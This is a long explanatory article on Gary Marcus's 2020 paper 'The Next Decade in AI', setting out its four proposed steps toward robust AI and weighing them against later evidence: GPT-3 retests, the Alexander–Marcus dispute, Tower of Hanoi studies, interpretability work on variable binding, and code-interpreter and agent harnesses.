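# Gary Marcus's 2020 paper "The Next Decade in AI" and how its claims fared as language models scaled

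## What did Marcus's 2020 paper claim?

In *The Next Decade in AI* (February 2020), Gary Marcus argued that larger neural networks and more data would not produce artificial intelligence (AI) that people could rely on, and he proposed four steps that might. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple connected units and learns by adjusting the strength of the connections until its outputs fit a set of examples. When there are many layers, the method is usually called "deep learning". Marcus is a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University who has long criticized the idea that neural networks alone will lead to reliable AI. He also had a stake in the subject as an entrepreneur. He ran a company called Robust.AI, and Uber had bought his earlier machine-learning company in 2016.

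### AI in early 2020

Marcus's main examples were early large language models. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word, which lets it continue a passage. The best-known one at the time was OpenAI's GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. Marcus had reviewed it a month earlier in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient, and he admired its fluency. Given "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent", it supplied "Greek", though nobody had programmed in a list of countries and languages. But when his prompt described two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five, and it scored about 20.6% on his pilot benchmark.

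Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had told The New Yorker that perfect prediction of the next word would be equivalent to understanding. Marcus replied in the same essay that people constantly understand sentences they could not have predicted. That is true, but it shows only that understanding does not require good prediction. It does not refute Sutskever's claim that perfect prediction would be enough for understanding.

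While Marcus was editing the paper, Google announced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 341 gigabytes of text. It was a direct test of scaling, which means improving a model by adding data, parameters and computing power. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked whether making a network bigger was enough for it to converse well, or whether it needed other components too. They believed Meena had shown that size was enough. Human raters judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Averaged over the two measures, the network alone scored 72%, and a filter and a better-tuned way of choosing words raised this to 79%, compared with 86% for people. Versions of Meena that predicted text better also scored higher with the raters, which suggested that further gains in prediction could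 bring a chatbot to human level.

The general case for this approach came from Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and reward. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviewed seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while, but general methods that could use far more computing power then overtook those programs. Sutton concluded that researchers should stop building in their ideas of things like space and objects, and build in only methods that can discover them.

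Marcus objected that Sutton's examples came from closed-ended tasks such as games and image labeling, whereas common sense is open-ended. A Go program never has to handle an event outside the rules of Go. The objection is reasonable, but it leaves out a counterexample from Sutton's essay. Sutton had also pointed out that statistics and computation had come to dominate all of natural language processing, and language is about as open-ended as tasks get.

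Marcus debated Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, in Montreal on 23 December 2019, two months before the paper. Montreal.AI's *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, the organizer's page, lists the paper among the follow-ups. Accounts of Bengio's position differ. AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) reported that the two agreed on hybrid systems, which combine deep learning with other methods, but disagreed over terminology and history. JPT's *The Case for Hybrid Artificial Intelligence*, a short notice of Marcus's paper, said Bengio had shunned hybrids on several occasions. Both accounts fit what Bengio wrote to Marcus after the debate. He expected deep learning to achieve something like symbolic computation, but with very different machinery from that of classical AI, the older tradition of programs that reason with explicit rules and facts. The two men therefore wanted AI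 to have many of the same abilities but disagreed about which mechanisms it needed to achieve them.

### Robust and pointillistic intelligence

Marcus set the goal of "robust artificial intelligence", meaning AI that applies what it knows systematically and reliably to a wide range of problems and transfers what it learns in one setting to another, as we would expect of an ordinary adult. He called this a modest goal. It requires less than superhuman ability or artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

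Marcus contrasted robust intelligence with "pointillistic" intelligence, which succeeds on many cases but fails on others that look much the same, in ways that are hard to predict. One vision system recognized school buses, but not a bus lying on its side on a snowy road. A reading system correctly named the quarterback who had played in a certain Super Bowl at 38, but named a different man after researchers added an irrelevant sentence about him. GPT-2 made similar errors about everyday situations. When told that six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, it gave the number of frogs as seventeen. When asked where clothes dropped off at the dry cleaners were, it answered "my mom's house". Both answers were of the right kind, but wrong. Larger models would soon do much better on questions like these, but Marcus meant the failures as symptoms of an underlying problem.

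### The identity function

Suppose a network must learn to copy four-digit binary numbers, and all its training examples are even: 0010 goes to 0010, 1000 to 1000, 1010 to 1010, 0100 to 0100. Most people see the rule at once. Marcus reported what a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network, does with it:

| Input | A person's answer | The network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1110 | 1110 | 1110 |
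| 0011 | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1001 | 1001 | 1000 |
| 1111 | 1111 | 1110 |

The network has never seen 1110, but it copies it correctly, because 1110 is even and so resembles the training examples. In the jargon, it lies within the training distribution, the range of cases that those examples represent. The odd numbers lie outside it, and there the network gets the last digit wrong every time. (Marcus also listed 1110 as the answer to 1101. His own explanation predicts 1100, so this is probably a misprint.)

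The network fails because the last digit was always 0 in training. Each output digit has its own unit with its own connections, and backpropagation, the usual training method, changes the weight of a connection by Δw = −ηδx, where x is the incoming signal, δ measures the error at the receiving end and η is a small constant. The digits are coded as 0 and 1, so x is always 0 for the last input, and training never changes the weights of the connections leading out of it. The last output unit is right in training whenever it produces 0, so it learns to produce 0 whatever the input. What the network learns about copying the first three digits doesn't carry over to the fourth. Marcus had found in 1998 that adding hidden layers or making them larger made no difference.

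An ordinary computer program avoids this problem by defining the task as f(x) = x, where the variable x can stand for any number. To copy 1111, the program binds x to 1111 and returns that value. The same operation works for every number, odd or even, including numbers the program has never processed. Symbol manipulation is this kind of computing, with variables, values bound to them, and operations defined for all values. In a later essay, *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus described it as treating thinking like a kind of algebra. He thought people manipulate symbols from very early in life. In an experiment he and colleagues published in 1999, seven-month-old infants picked up the pattern in "la ta ta" and recognized it in strings made entirely of new syllables.

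The network's answer is not a logical error, since four even numbers fit the rule "copy the first three digits and write 0" as well as they fit "copy everything". But people do not take the examples that way, and an AI meant to behave like an ordinary adult has to generalize roughly as adults do. A more important limit is that the example covers only multilayer perceptrons with a particular way of coding the input. Marcus attributed the failure to networks "of certain sorts" and added that the details depend heavily on how one sets the problem up. He gave other cases of poor extrapolation, including a system that could add a string of six 1s but not seven, but he did not give the identity test to GPT-2, which has a different architecture, the Transformer. His evidence about GPT-2 was its answers to prompts.

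### The four steps

The first step was a hybrid architecture that combined symbol manipulation, which handles abstractions well but has no good way of learning by itself, with deep learning, which learns from huge amounts of data but, in Marcus's view, handles abstractions badly. He defined hybrids broadly and counted many existing systems among them. Google Search used a symbolic database of facts, the Knowledge Graph, together with neural language models. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined neural networks with a search through a tree of possible moves. OpenAI's robot hand solved Rubik's Cube with a network to move the fingers and a conventional algorithm to work out the moves. Marcus had already pointed out that the algorithm, not deep learning, had computed the robot's solution, and others had answered that with further training the robot could have learned that part too, according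 to DeepLearning.AI's *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*.

The second step was to give machines large amounts of knowledge, much of it abstract and causal, such as the knowledge that if you break a bottle containing a liquid, some of the liquid will probably escape. Unlike a fact such as the capital of Kentucky, this applies to bottles of any size and to drinks nobody has invented yet. GPT-2 applied such knowledge inconsistently, and one completion said the water from the broken bottle "will probably roll". Marcus thought machines would have to learn most of this knowledge, but he wanted them to start with built-in frameworks for time, space and causality, because a learner that already knows roughly what the world is like has fewer possibilities to sort through. Convolution was a respectable precedent, since it builds into image networks the assumption that a feature is the same wherever it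 appears in the picture. Bengio had accepted convolution in the debate because it takes only three lines of code, but he was wary of building in much more. Sutton had listed space and objects among the things to leave out. The two sides disagreed most on this step, and Marcus conceded that he knew of no system that could learn general axioms like those he and two colleagues had written by hand for containers.

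The third step, reasoning, meant drawing conclusions from general knowledge instead of storing every case, even when information is incomplete. For example, at noon a child is alone in a room with a closed jar that holds a cookie. Five minutes later, the jar is closed and the cookie is gone. Anyone can infer that the child opened the jar, took out the cookie, ate it and closed the jar, but not whether the child ate the cookie before or after closing the jar.

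The fourth was to build cognitive models automatically. A cognitive model is an internal record of who and what is present, what they are like and what has happened, updated as new information arrives. For example, if you hear that someone put two books on an empty shelf and then added another, you picture a shelf with three books. Marcus argued that Meena had no such record even of itself. When asked, it named Avenged Sevenfold as both its favorite and its least favorite band.

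To illustrate the last three steps, Marcus used Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat started in 1984 to write common sense in formal logic. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, estimated that its roughly one million handcrafted axioms had taken a person-century of work, and by 2020 Marcus put the effort at thousands of person-years. Marcus acknowledged that the payoff had not been compelling and that most people who knew of Cyc considered it a failure. But he was impressed by a demonstration from Lenat, in *What AI Can Learn From Romeo & Juliet*. Cyc had general knowledge relevant to the play, such as that a certain poison kills instantly and that a dead person does not have to marry anyone. It also had a cognitive model of the plot, which listed the facts at each moment and what the characters knew and believed. By reasoning over both, it drew inferences about the story that Marcus considered far more sophisticated,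 and far easier to inspect, than anything deep learning had produced.

But Cyc could not read the play. Human engineers had translated it into logic, and because Cyc had no vision and only a limited language interface, someone had to do the same for any other problem before Cyc could work on it. Cyc could represent a rich cognitive model and reason with it, but could not derive one itself. Marcus said it would be progress if a system could take an ordinary Wikipedia plot summary and derive a model as detailed as the one Cyc's programmers had made, in a form that other programs could reason over.

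A skeptic could take the same demonstration as an argument for Sutton, since decades of handwork had produced a program that still needed people to read for it. Danny Lange, head of AI at the software company Unity, made a similar case against Marcus in March 2020, in MIT Technology Review's *A debate between AI experts shows a battle over the technology’s future*. He compared symbolic AI to building a mechanical horse instead of inventing the combustion engine, and described their difference as whether engineers give the system its intelligence or the system learns it. This is a little unfair to Marcus, who agreed that hand-coding could never cover enough and wanted machines to learn most of what they know. But Lange thought a network with enough data and a suitable design would learn abstractions without any symbolic machinery, and Marcus disagreed.

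### What later events could check

Much of the paper is advice about research priorities, which events cannot refute. Four of Marcus's claims are more definite:

1. Hybrids that combine learning with symbol manipulation are necessary for robust AI, but not sufficient. He called it a "strong prediction" that robust AI would turn out to be of this type, though in other places he spoke of a conjecture.
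2. AI systems that do not reason over detailed, structured internal models of the world "will forever resemble GPT-2", getting some things right and letting us down when circumstances depart from the training data. He described this as his strongest and most central claim.
3. More data alone is "probably" not going to produce cognitive models. A little further on the "probably" has gone, and expecting such models and reasoning to emerge from larger and larger training corpora is "like waiting for a miracle".
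4. Within a few years, many people will wonder why deep learning tried for so long to do without symbols.

The fourth claim is a forecast about opinion, so it could come true or fail regardless of how AI systems performed. The third is about larger training corpora, so improvements from other changes, such as a new kind of training or an added tool, would not refute it. The first depends on how one recognizes a hybrid, which Marcus saw might be hard. People could unknowingly build a neural network that manipulates symbols, since any computation can be implemented in many ways. He borrowed an older distinction between networks that implement symbol manipulation and networks that replace it, and he objected to the second kind. Neither a system's label nor its success is enough to show which kind it is.

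Marcus therefore proposed examining whether the internal parts of a successful neural network map onto those of symbol manipulation, namely variables, values bound to them, and operations over them. He would count a perfect mapping as a win for both neural networks and symbol manipulation, whatever the designers intended, and no mapping at all as a loss for symbol manipulation. His "strong bet" was that any robust system would have some mechanism for binding variables and operating on them.

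The test is fair in that Marcus specified in advance a result that would prove him wrong. It is also demanding for his opponents, because a network trained without symbols in mind could succeed completely and still not count against him until somebody worked out how it did so. He expected that work to be slow, like reverse engineering brains. He also described only the two extremes, and gave no rule for scoring a network in which only some parts behave like variables, or do so only roughly.

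Marcus also gave few numbers. He didn't say how often a system may fail and still be robust, or on which tasks, and "an ordinary adult" is a loose standard because adults make mistakes too. He gave hardly any dates apart from "within a few years" and the decade in the title. Near the end he wrote, "Nothing requires us to abandon deep learning", and he asked for it to be used alongside prior knowledge, reasoning and cognitive models. He left open whether deep learning or some more efficient successor would do the learning in the hybrids he wanted.

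## Did larger language models overcome the limits the paper described?

Later models soon answered most of Marcus's sample questions correctly. He had presented earlier models' wrong answers as symptoms of an underlying problem, so correct answers alone do not show that the problem is gone.

### The sample questions on later models

Marcus published two sets of questions in early 2020, and most retests used the set that is not in the paper. In his January article in The Gradient, he asked about trophies, plates of cookies, dropped anvils and people who grew up in Hamburg. The February paper included the dry cleaner, the frogs and several tests of general knowledge. One of these tests followed the psychologist Frank Keil's experiments, which contrasted a thing's appearance with its nature. GPT-2 wrote that a raccoon in a skunk costume "will be a skunk". Another test described a tea kettle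 with its lid on, so that water could come out only through the spout, but GPT-2 never mentioned a spout in three attempts. Marcus chose this example because people rarely write such things down, so a machine would need to derive the answer from general knowledge about containers.

GPT-3 appeared in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. That August, Marcus and Ernest Davis, a New York University computer scientist who often works with him, published the results of 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. OpenAI had not given them access, so Douglas Summers-Stay ran the tests for them, nearly all at two temperature settings. At temperature 0, GPT-3 always gives the continuation to which it assigns the highest probability, and at 0.7 its output is partly random.

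They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had written the questions to be hard, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped any that the game answered sensibly. The totals are therefore a poor guide to how GPT-3 did on ordinary questions, but the answers show how uneven it was. GPT-3 correctly inferred from a passing mention of a Masonic lodge in some directions that a distracted walker had gone too far. In another answer, a teaspoon of grape juice in a glass of cranberry juice killed the drinker. GPT-3 also correctly calculated that 22 of 60 potential jurors remained after 38 left, but only after the testers deleted a space at the end of the prompt.

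The 157 tests included three of the paper's own questions. In June 2022, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported in *My Bet* that he had asked a newer version of GPT-3 one of them.

| Question in the 2020 paper | GPT-2 (Marcus, 2020) | GPT-3 (Marcus and Davis, August 2020) | Newer GPT-3 (Alexander, June 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the clothes I left at the dry cleaners? | "at my mom's house" | "I have a lot of clothes" | "at the dry cleaner's" |
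| Six frogs, two leave, three join | seventeen | seven | not tested |
| What happens to toy soldiers if their bottle breaks? | they "follow you in there" | they are "angry" | not tested |
| What is a raccoon in a skunk costume? | a skunk | not tested | not tested |
| Where can water leave a kettle with its lid on? | "the top half of the kettle" | not tested | not tested |

GPT-3 did not clearly succeed even on the frog-counting problem. When a similar prompt described 15 trophies on a shelf, with five sold and one added, it gave the new total as 15 instead of 11.

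GPT-3 did better on the January questions, though the testers changed the conditions. In *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong gave GPT-3 a prompt in which the physicist Stephen Hawking was answering "clearly and correctly", then asked six questions, some adapted from Marcus. GPT-3 got five right but answered that three plates with one cookie each held eight cookies. It then generated the questioner's next line, which corrected the answer to three. The contributor added that Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, had already rerun Marcus's examples more thoroughly, with the same results.

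Gwern argued in *GPT-3* that a good answer shows a model has some knowledge, but a bad answer may show only that the prompt was poor. For him the question was "not whether a given prompt works, but whether any prompt works". That is a sensible way to test what a model can do at its best. But Marcus was writing about what people can count on, and someone who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which prompt will produce it.

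In February 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, described the wider pattern, in which critics listed problems that models failed, the next model solved them, and the critics made another list. Three years earlier, Alexander and Marcus had argued over what that pattern means.

### Alexander against Marcus

Alexander gave the newer GPT-3 nine of the January 2020 prompts that GPT-2 had failed. It got five clearly right and two wrong, and the other two depended on how strictly he marked them. He then tried six that the original GPT-3 had failed in August 2020, and scored the newer version at 4.5 out of 6. To check whether OpenAI had added Marcus's examples to the training data, he also tried a similar question each time, and he reported that it had not. Alexander accepted that Marcus might still be right that GPT models lacked some kind of intelligence,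 but argued that none of the failures Marcus had listed revealed it, since they had disappeared within the next model or two.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that the models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, but he saw no reason to think they had acquired cognitive models of the world. He thought they had more word sequences to match against. He also said his published examples might have entered the training data, which OpenAI kept secret. Alexander's similar questions partly address this concern, but he did not list them, so nobody else could check how similar they were.

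Davis found a more serious problem with the method. Alexander had retested only the questions that the older model got wrong, so he could see improvements but not new mistakes. If two models each answer a different half of a set of questions correctly, the second will look better than the first when it is tested only on the questions the first one failed. Davis reran the full set from August 2020 and found a much smaller improvement. The newer version gave fewer absurd answers, but it also got some questions wrong that the older one had got right. His and Marcus's own selection had the opposite bias, because they had screened out questions that a version of GPT-3 could answer, so neither side's score is a fair measure of progress.

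Marcus identified the newer version of GPT-3 as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The gains between the two versions are therefore poor evidence that scaling alone improves models, though the earlier gains from GPT-2 to GPT-3 are much better evidence.

Marcus also reported a new failure. When Davis prompted GPT-3 with "Sally's cow died yesterday. When will the cow be alive again?" and told it to think step by step, it allowed a few hours for the burial and nine months for the birth of a new cow. *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* includes a variant that names the cow and asks whether she will "ever" be alive again, to which GPT-3 correctly answered no. So GPT-3 could state that a dead cow stays dead, but it did not use that fact to reject a question that assumed the opposite.

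A few days later, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander suggested that people have no separate faculty for modeling the world either. On his account, the brain learns to predict simple patterns and then more abstract ones, and some of the most abstract work roughly like a model of the world. A network could develop the same way as it got larger. He was only about 50% confident of this, but he didn't see how Marcus had ruled it out, because each GPT solved more problems than the last. Marcus had also not named any kind of problem that GPTs would always fail to solve.

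Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. This is awkward for the 2020 paper, which describes how easily Marcus's daughter, aged five and a half, worked out whether an elephant or a house would fit on a mat. One child is very little data, but the result suggests that someone can get many of these questions wrong and still have a model of the world.

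Marcus complained that Alexander had portrayed him as treating GPT's failures as proof, and Alexander relayed the complaint to his readers in *Open Thread 228*. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus answered his title question with "Probably so".

Marcus and Alexander both expected later models to do better, so higher scores alone could not show which of them was right. If Alexander was right, errors should become rare on all kinds of question, including new questions, reworded questions and longer versions of old ones. Marcus's view implied that models would improve on familiar kinds of question, but that small changes would still cause errors. To test these predictions, researchers need to ask unpublished questions repeatedly and in several versions, including versions of questions that earlier models got right. They also need to look inside the networks, because either kind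 of mechanism could produce good behavior.

### Are the models reliable now?

Kelly and colleagues at Google published a test along these lines, *Humanity's First Exam*. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and the researchers built them from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Of the 18 models they tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, so the leading models now rarely fail simple questions like those Marcus put to GPT-2. When the researchers required a model to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average for those five fell to 86%.

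That drop partly supports Marcus, since it means a single right answer still overstates what users can count on. It less clearly shows pointillistic intelligence, because a system that slipped at random on 3% of its tries would get five in a row right about 86% of the time, and people slip too. The kind of error is more informative, since visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and extra reasoning helped much less with visual errors than with text. The school bus on its side therefore illustrates what remains difficult better than the frogs do.

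LLMs did less well on long problems. In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested LLMs on puzzles that get longer while their rules stay the same. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. The LLMs had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list.

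The researchers compared ordinary LLMs with "reasoning" versions, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. The ordinary models did as well or better on the smallest towers, and the reasoning versions did better on medium ones. On large towers both scored zero. The reasoning version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly always right with five disks and never right with ten. The reasoning models began to write less working as the towers approached the size at which the models failed, even though they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt made little difference.

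Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with the help of Claude. He pointed out that another of Apple's puzzles, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Apple had counted those cases as failures by the models. This mistake invalidates those scores but does not affect the Tower of Hanoi results.

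His objection about output limits is only partly right. The models could write at most about 64,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a move takes about ten tokens, a complete solution for ten disks takes about 10,000, so the limit does not by itself explain the failures there. With thirteen or more disks, a complete solution would not fit, so a score of zero is not evidence about the models' reasoning.

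Lawsen also found that models could write a short program that solved the puzzle for fifteen disks, so they could produce the method even though they could not reliably carry it out by hand for hundreds of steps. Plenty of adults would also lose their place in a thousand moves, which makes this a harsh test of Marcus's "ordinary adult" standard, but it fairly tests his narrower point about symbol manipulation, that an ordinary program performs the thousandth step as dependably as the first. In November 2025 Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used LLMs to solve a tower of twenty disks, which takes over a million moves. They gave each move to a separate run of a small LLM and had repeated runs vote on the answer. They achieved the reliability that the models Apple tested had lacked through this way of organizing the work, not through a larger network.

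In 2026, Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University compared a hybrid system with neural systems by having simulated robots attempt a version of the Tower of Hanoi with blocks. The hybrid used a symbolic planner to choose the moves and learned controllers to carry them out. The neural systems were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best neural system 34%. With four blocks, which none of the systems had seen in training, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural systems failed every time.

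The result is good evidence for hybrids in robotics, at least where the task has clear rules that a planner can use. It is much weaker evidence about LLMs. A robot that drops a block fails even if it planned correctly, and the networks in the study were far smaller than the leading LLMs and trained for a different job. The researchers also did not test whether a larger network would have closed the gap.

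### Variables and world models inside networks

Marcus's mapping test requires evidence about mechanism. The best evidence for variable binding comes from Yang and colleagues, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave LLMs a few short sequences of arbitrary words that followed a pattern, such as ABA or ABB, and then the start of a new sequence with different words. To finish it, the model had to apply the pattern to words it had not seen in that role. The infants Marcus studied had recognized the same kind of pattern in "la ta ta".

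To find out how the models did this, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts in which the same word stood for A in one and B in the other. They then copied the output of a single attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, from one run into the other. If the model's answer changed as though the word had switched roles, that head carried information about the role and not just about the word.

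They found three groups of heads that worked in sequence. Heads in the early layers converted each word into something like a variable, based on whether it matched other words in the sequence. Heads in the middle layers predicted which variable should come next, and later heads retrieved the word that belonged to that variable. When the researchers disabled these heads, the models did worse at the task.

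These groups correspond quite well to the variables, operations over variables and bound values on Marcus's list. The network developed them while learning to predict text, without anyone designing them in. By the rule in his paper, that is a success for both neural networks and symbol manipulation. It also weakens the case for building such machinery in by hand. But the match is for one simple task. It does not show that LLMs use the same heads to keep track of dry cleaning, or that the mechanism works for every value, as a program's variables do.

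In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues looked for a Newtonian world model in a Transformer and did not find one. They had trained the Transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, which it learned to do almost perfectly. Newton explained such orbits by a force that depends on the masses of two bodies and the distance between them, F = Gm₁m₂/r². To test whether the Transformer had learned anything equivalent, the researchers trained it a little further to give the force on each planet, then used a program to search for the formula that best fit its answers. The resulting formulas made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

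The network predicted orbits very well without learning the general law behind them, which is what Marcus had warned about. It may still have had some internal model. Kepler worked out that planets follow ellipses before Newton was born, and a network could predict their positions from the shape of the orbit without representing any force. The network was also small and trained only on orbits, so the result does not carry over directly to LLMs.

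*From Kepler to Newton*, a February 2026 follow-up by Liu and colleagues, identified what was missing by training Transformers on the same kind of problem with different built-in assumptions. When the network treated positions as continuous quantities and was trained on slightly noisy data, it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When the researchers also restricted it to the most recent positions, so that it could no longer fit a curve to the whole orbit, it developed an internal representation of Newton's force. They had not given it the law of gravity or any symbolic machinery. Their changes were closer to convolution, the small built-in assumption about images that Marcus had cited as a precedent. In this case, Marcus was right that starting assumptions matter and that accurate prediction alone may not produce the right model, but the network did not need symbols to find it.

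## Has AI become the hybrid the paper called for?

GPT-2 simply took in text and produced more text, without other software to assist it. By 2026 the leading LLMs usually worked inside a harness, the conventional software that runs a model's tools, manages its input text and checks or routes its outputs. Marcus regards this combination as the hybrid he asked for in the first of his four steps. It certainly joins neural networks to conventional programs, but his critics dispute whether that was ever in doubt, and whether the conventional part is why the systems improved.

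### Marcus's case

His first example was the code interpreter, a tool that OpenAI added to its chatbot in 2023. The LLM writes a short Python program, ordinary software runs it, and the LLM reads the result. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, published in July 2025, Marcus described what this did for crosswords. ChatGPT, apparently without the tool, drew a grid and listed one of the down words as REACT, although the letters in that column spelled RCRCT. OpenAI's o3 model wrote code and built correct grids far faster than Marcus could by hand. The explanation is the same as for the identity function. A program that compares letters works the same way on every column, whatever was in the training data.

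His other example was Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had just launched. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, tools raised its score from roughly a quarter to about two-fifths. The tools included web search, which supplies facts as well as symbol manipulation, so symbol manipulation may not explain the whole gain. Marcus also took the scores without tools as a sign that scaling had reached diminishing returns. But he admitted that the units on the graph's horizontal axis were unclear, so the graph is a poor guide to how fast returns were falling.

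In April 2026 Marcus found a bigger example in the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he pointed to a component named print.ts, which by his account had 3,167 lines and 486 branch points, with IF-THEN conditions nested twelve deep. He wrote that the founders of AI would have recognized it at once. He called the symbolic part a mess, but concluded that Anthropic had turned to classical AI because LLMs were too erratic for this part of the work. By his figures, Claude Code does contain a lot of hand-written control logic. But any large program that handles files, permissions and interruptions has hundreds of branches, and their number doesn't measure how much they improve the code that Claude writes.

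In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argued that AI needs more than scaling, and called hybrids the most promising path to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning. They also described the field as a "broad church".

Marcus claims success for only one of the four steps in his program. In the Claude Code post, he wrote that the first step had "already come to pass". On X on 27 May 2026, he was slightly more cautious and said the field had gone a long way toward it. He saw little progress on the other three: explicit knowledge that machines can interpret, reliable reasoning from incomplete information, and world models, his later name for cognitive models. He blamed an excessive commitment to pure scaling and thought AGI might exist by now if the field had followed all his suggestions, though nobody can test that.

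### What counts as neurosymbolic?

A commenter in *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, an online discussion of the July 2025 essay, joked that if Python counts, AI companies have been "winning" by Marcus's standard since 2022. The joke contains a serious objection. Marcus observed in 2020 that all the world's browsers and operating systems, and the programs that run neural networks, depend on symbol manipulation. In that sense even GPT-2 depended on it, because an ordinary program fed the model text and selected its words. If this were enough to make GPT-2 a hybrid, the prediction that robust AI would be a hybrid could not fail.

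Marcus calls GPT-2 a pure LLM and mostly reserves the term "neurosymbolic" for systems in which symbolic algorithms directly do part of the work. This distinction is sensible, but he doesn't always keep to it. For example, he guessed that GPT-4 was not a pure LLM because its guardrails probably included some symbolic filters. Google's Meena also had a filter, but he did not list Meena among his hybrids in 2020.

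Other specialists also use "neurosymbolic" broadly. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applies it to work that brings the neural and symbolic traditions together "for added value". François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Marcus quotes, considers an LLM with a code interpreter obviously neurosymbolic.

Some critics accuse Marcus of redefining "hybrid" after LLMs succeeded. The accusation is wrong, because he had already counted Google Search, AlphaGo and OpenAI's Rubik's Cube robot as hybrids in the 2020 paper. He noted that OpenAI had not presented the robot as a hybrid. Its neural network and conventional algorithm divided the work much as an LLM and Python do. Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb, two specialists in the field, credited him in *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020) with trying to define what makes a system hybrid.

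But Marcus's consistency also makes his prediction less impressive. If one of the world's most widely used AI systems was already a hybrid in 2020, it was not bold to predict that a future robust system would be one too. He also claimed that hybrids were necessary, and a hybrid's success does not show that a network without tools would have failed.

Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher with a background in cognitive science, sees LLMs that use external symbols as fulfilling an old idea from connectionism, which explains the mind in terms of neural networks. In 1986 some connectionists, including Hinton, suggested that people do long multiplication by writing digits down and responding to what they see, one familiar step at a time. On this view, a network can learn to use symbols as people learn to use paper, without symbolic machinery of its own. Marcus objects that companies build in the code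 interpreter rather than leaving the network to learn it. They do, but the network still has to learn when to call the interpreter and what program to write. The success of code interpreters is therefore consistent with both the connectionist and symbolic traditions.

Two other well-known researchers object to hybrids as a research strategy. Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, told Nature in 2025 that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". The same article, which also appeared in Scientific American as *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, quoted Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, as calling neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn. Backpropagation needs small changes in a weight to cause small changes in the output, but a logical rule either applies or does not.

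These objections apply more strongly to some hybrids than others. A code interpreter stays outside the network, so backpropagation doesn't have to pass through it. It contains no hand-written knowledge of crosswords or tax law, and it lets the model use more computation, which is what Sutton recommends. His warning applies better to systems like Cyc, or to a harness full of special rules that the next model may not need. In a 2025 survey, most members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence agreed with Marcus that neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence, and most thought that reaching it would require a large symbolic component.

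### Better models or better harnesses?

Marcus wrote that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling" but because it is neurosymbolic. One can test this by keeping the model fixed and changing the software around it, then doing the reverse.

SWE-bench makes both comparisons possible. In this benchmark, an AI system tries to fix real bugs in open-source software, and tests check whether each fix works. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues introduced a harness called SWE-agent in 2024 and tried GPT-4 Turbo in several arrangements on 300 of these problems. The model solved under 3% when it received some relevant files and had to write the fix directly. It solved 11% with an ordinary command line, which let it look through files and run code, and 18% with SWE-agent's purpose-built commands.

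The same research group later wrote mini-SWE-agent, which has a core of about a hundred lines of Python and gives the model only a command line. They used it to compare models on 500 SWE-bench problems that people had checked. A version of GPT-4o from November 2024 solved about 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released a year later, solved about 74%. Mini-SWE-agent was far simpler than Claude Code and essentially the same for both models. Some of the newer model's advantage may come from having seen the public fixes in training, but probably not most of it.

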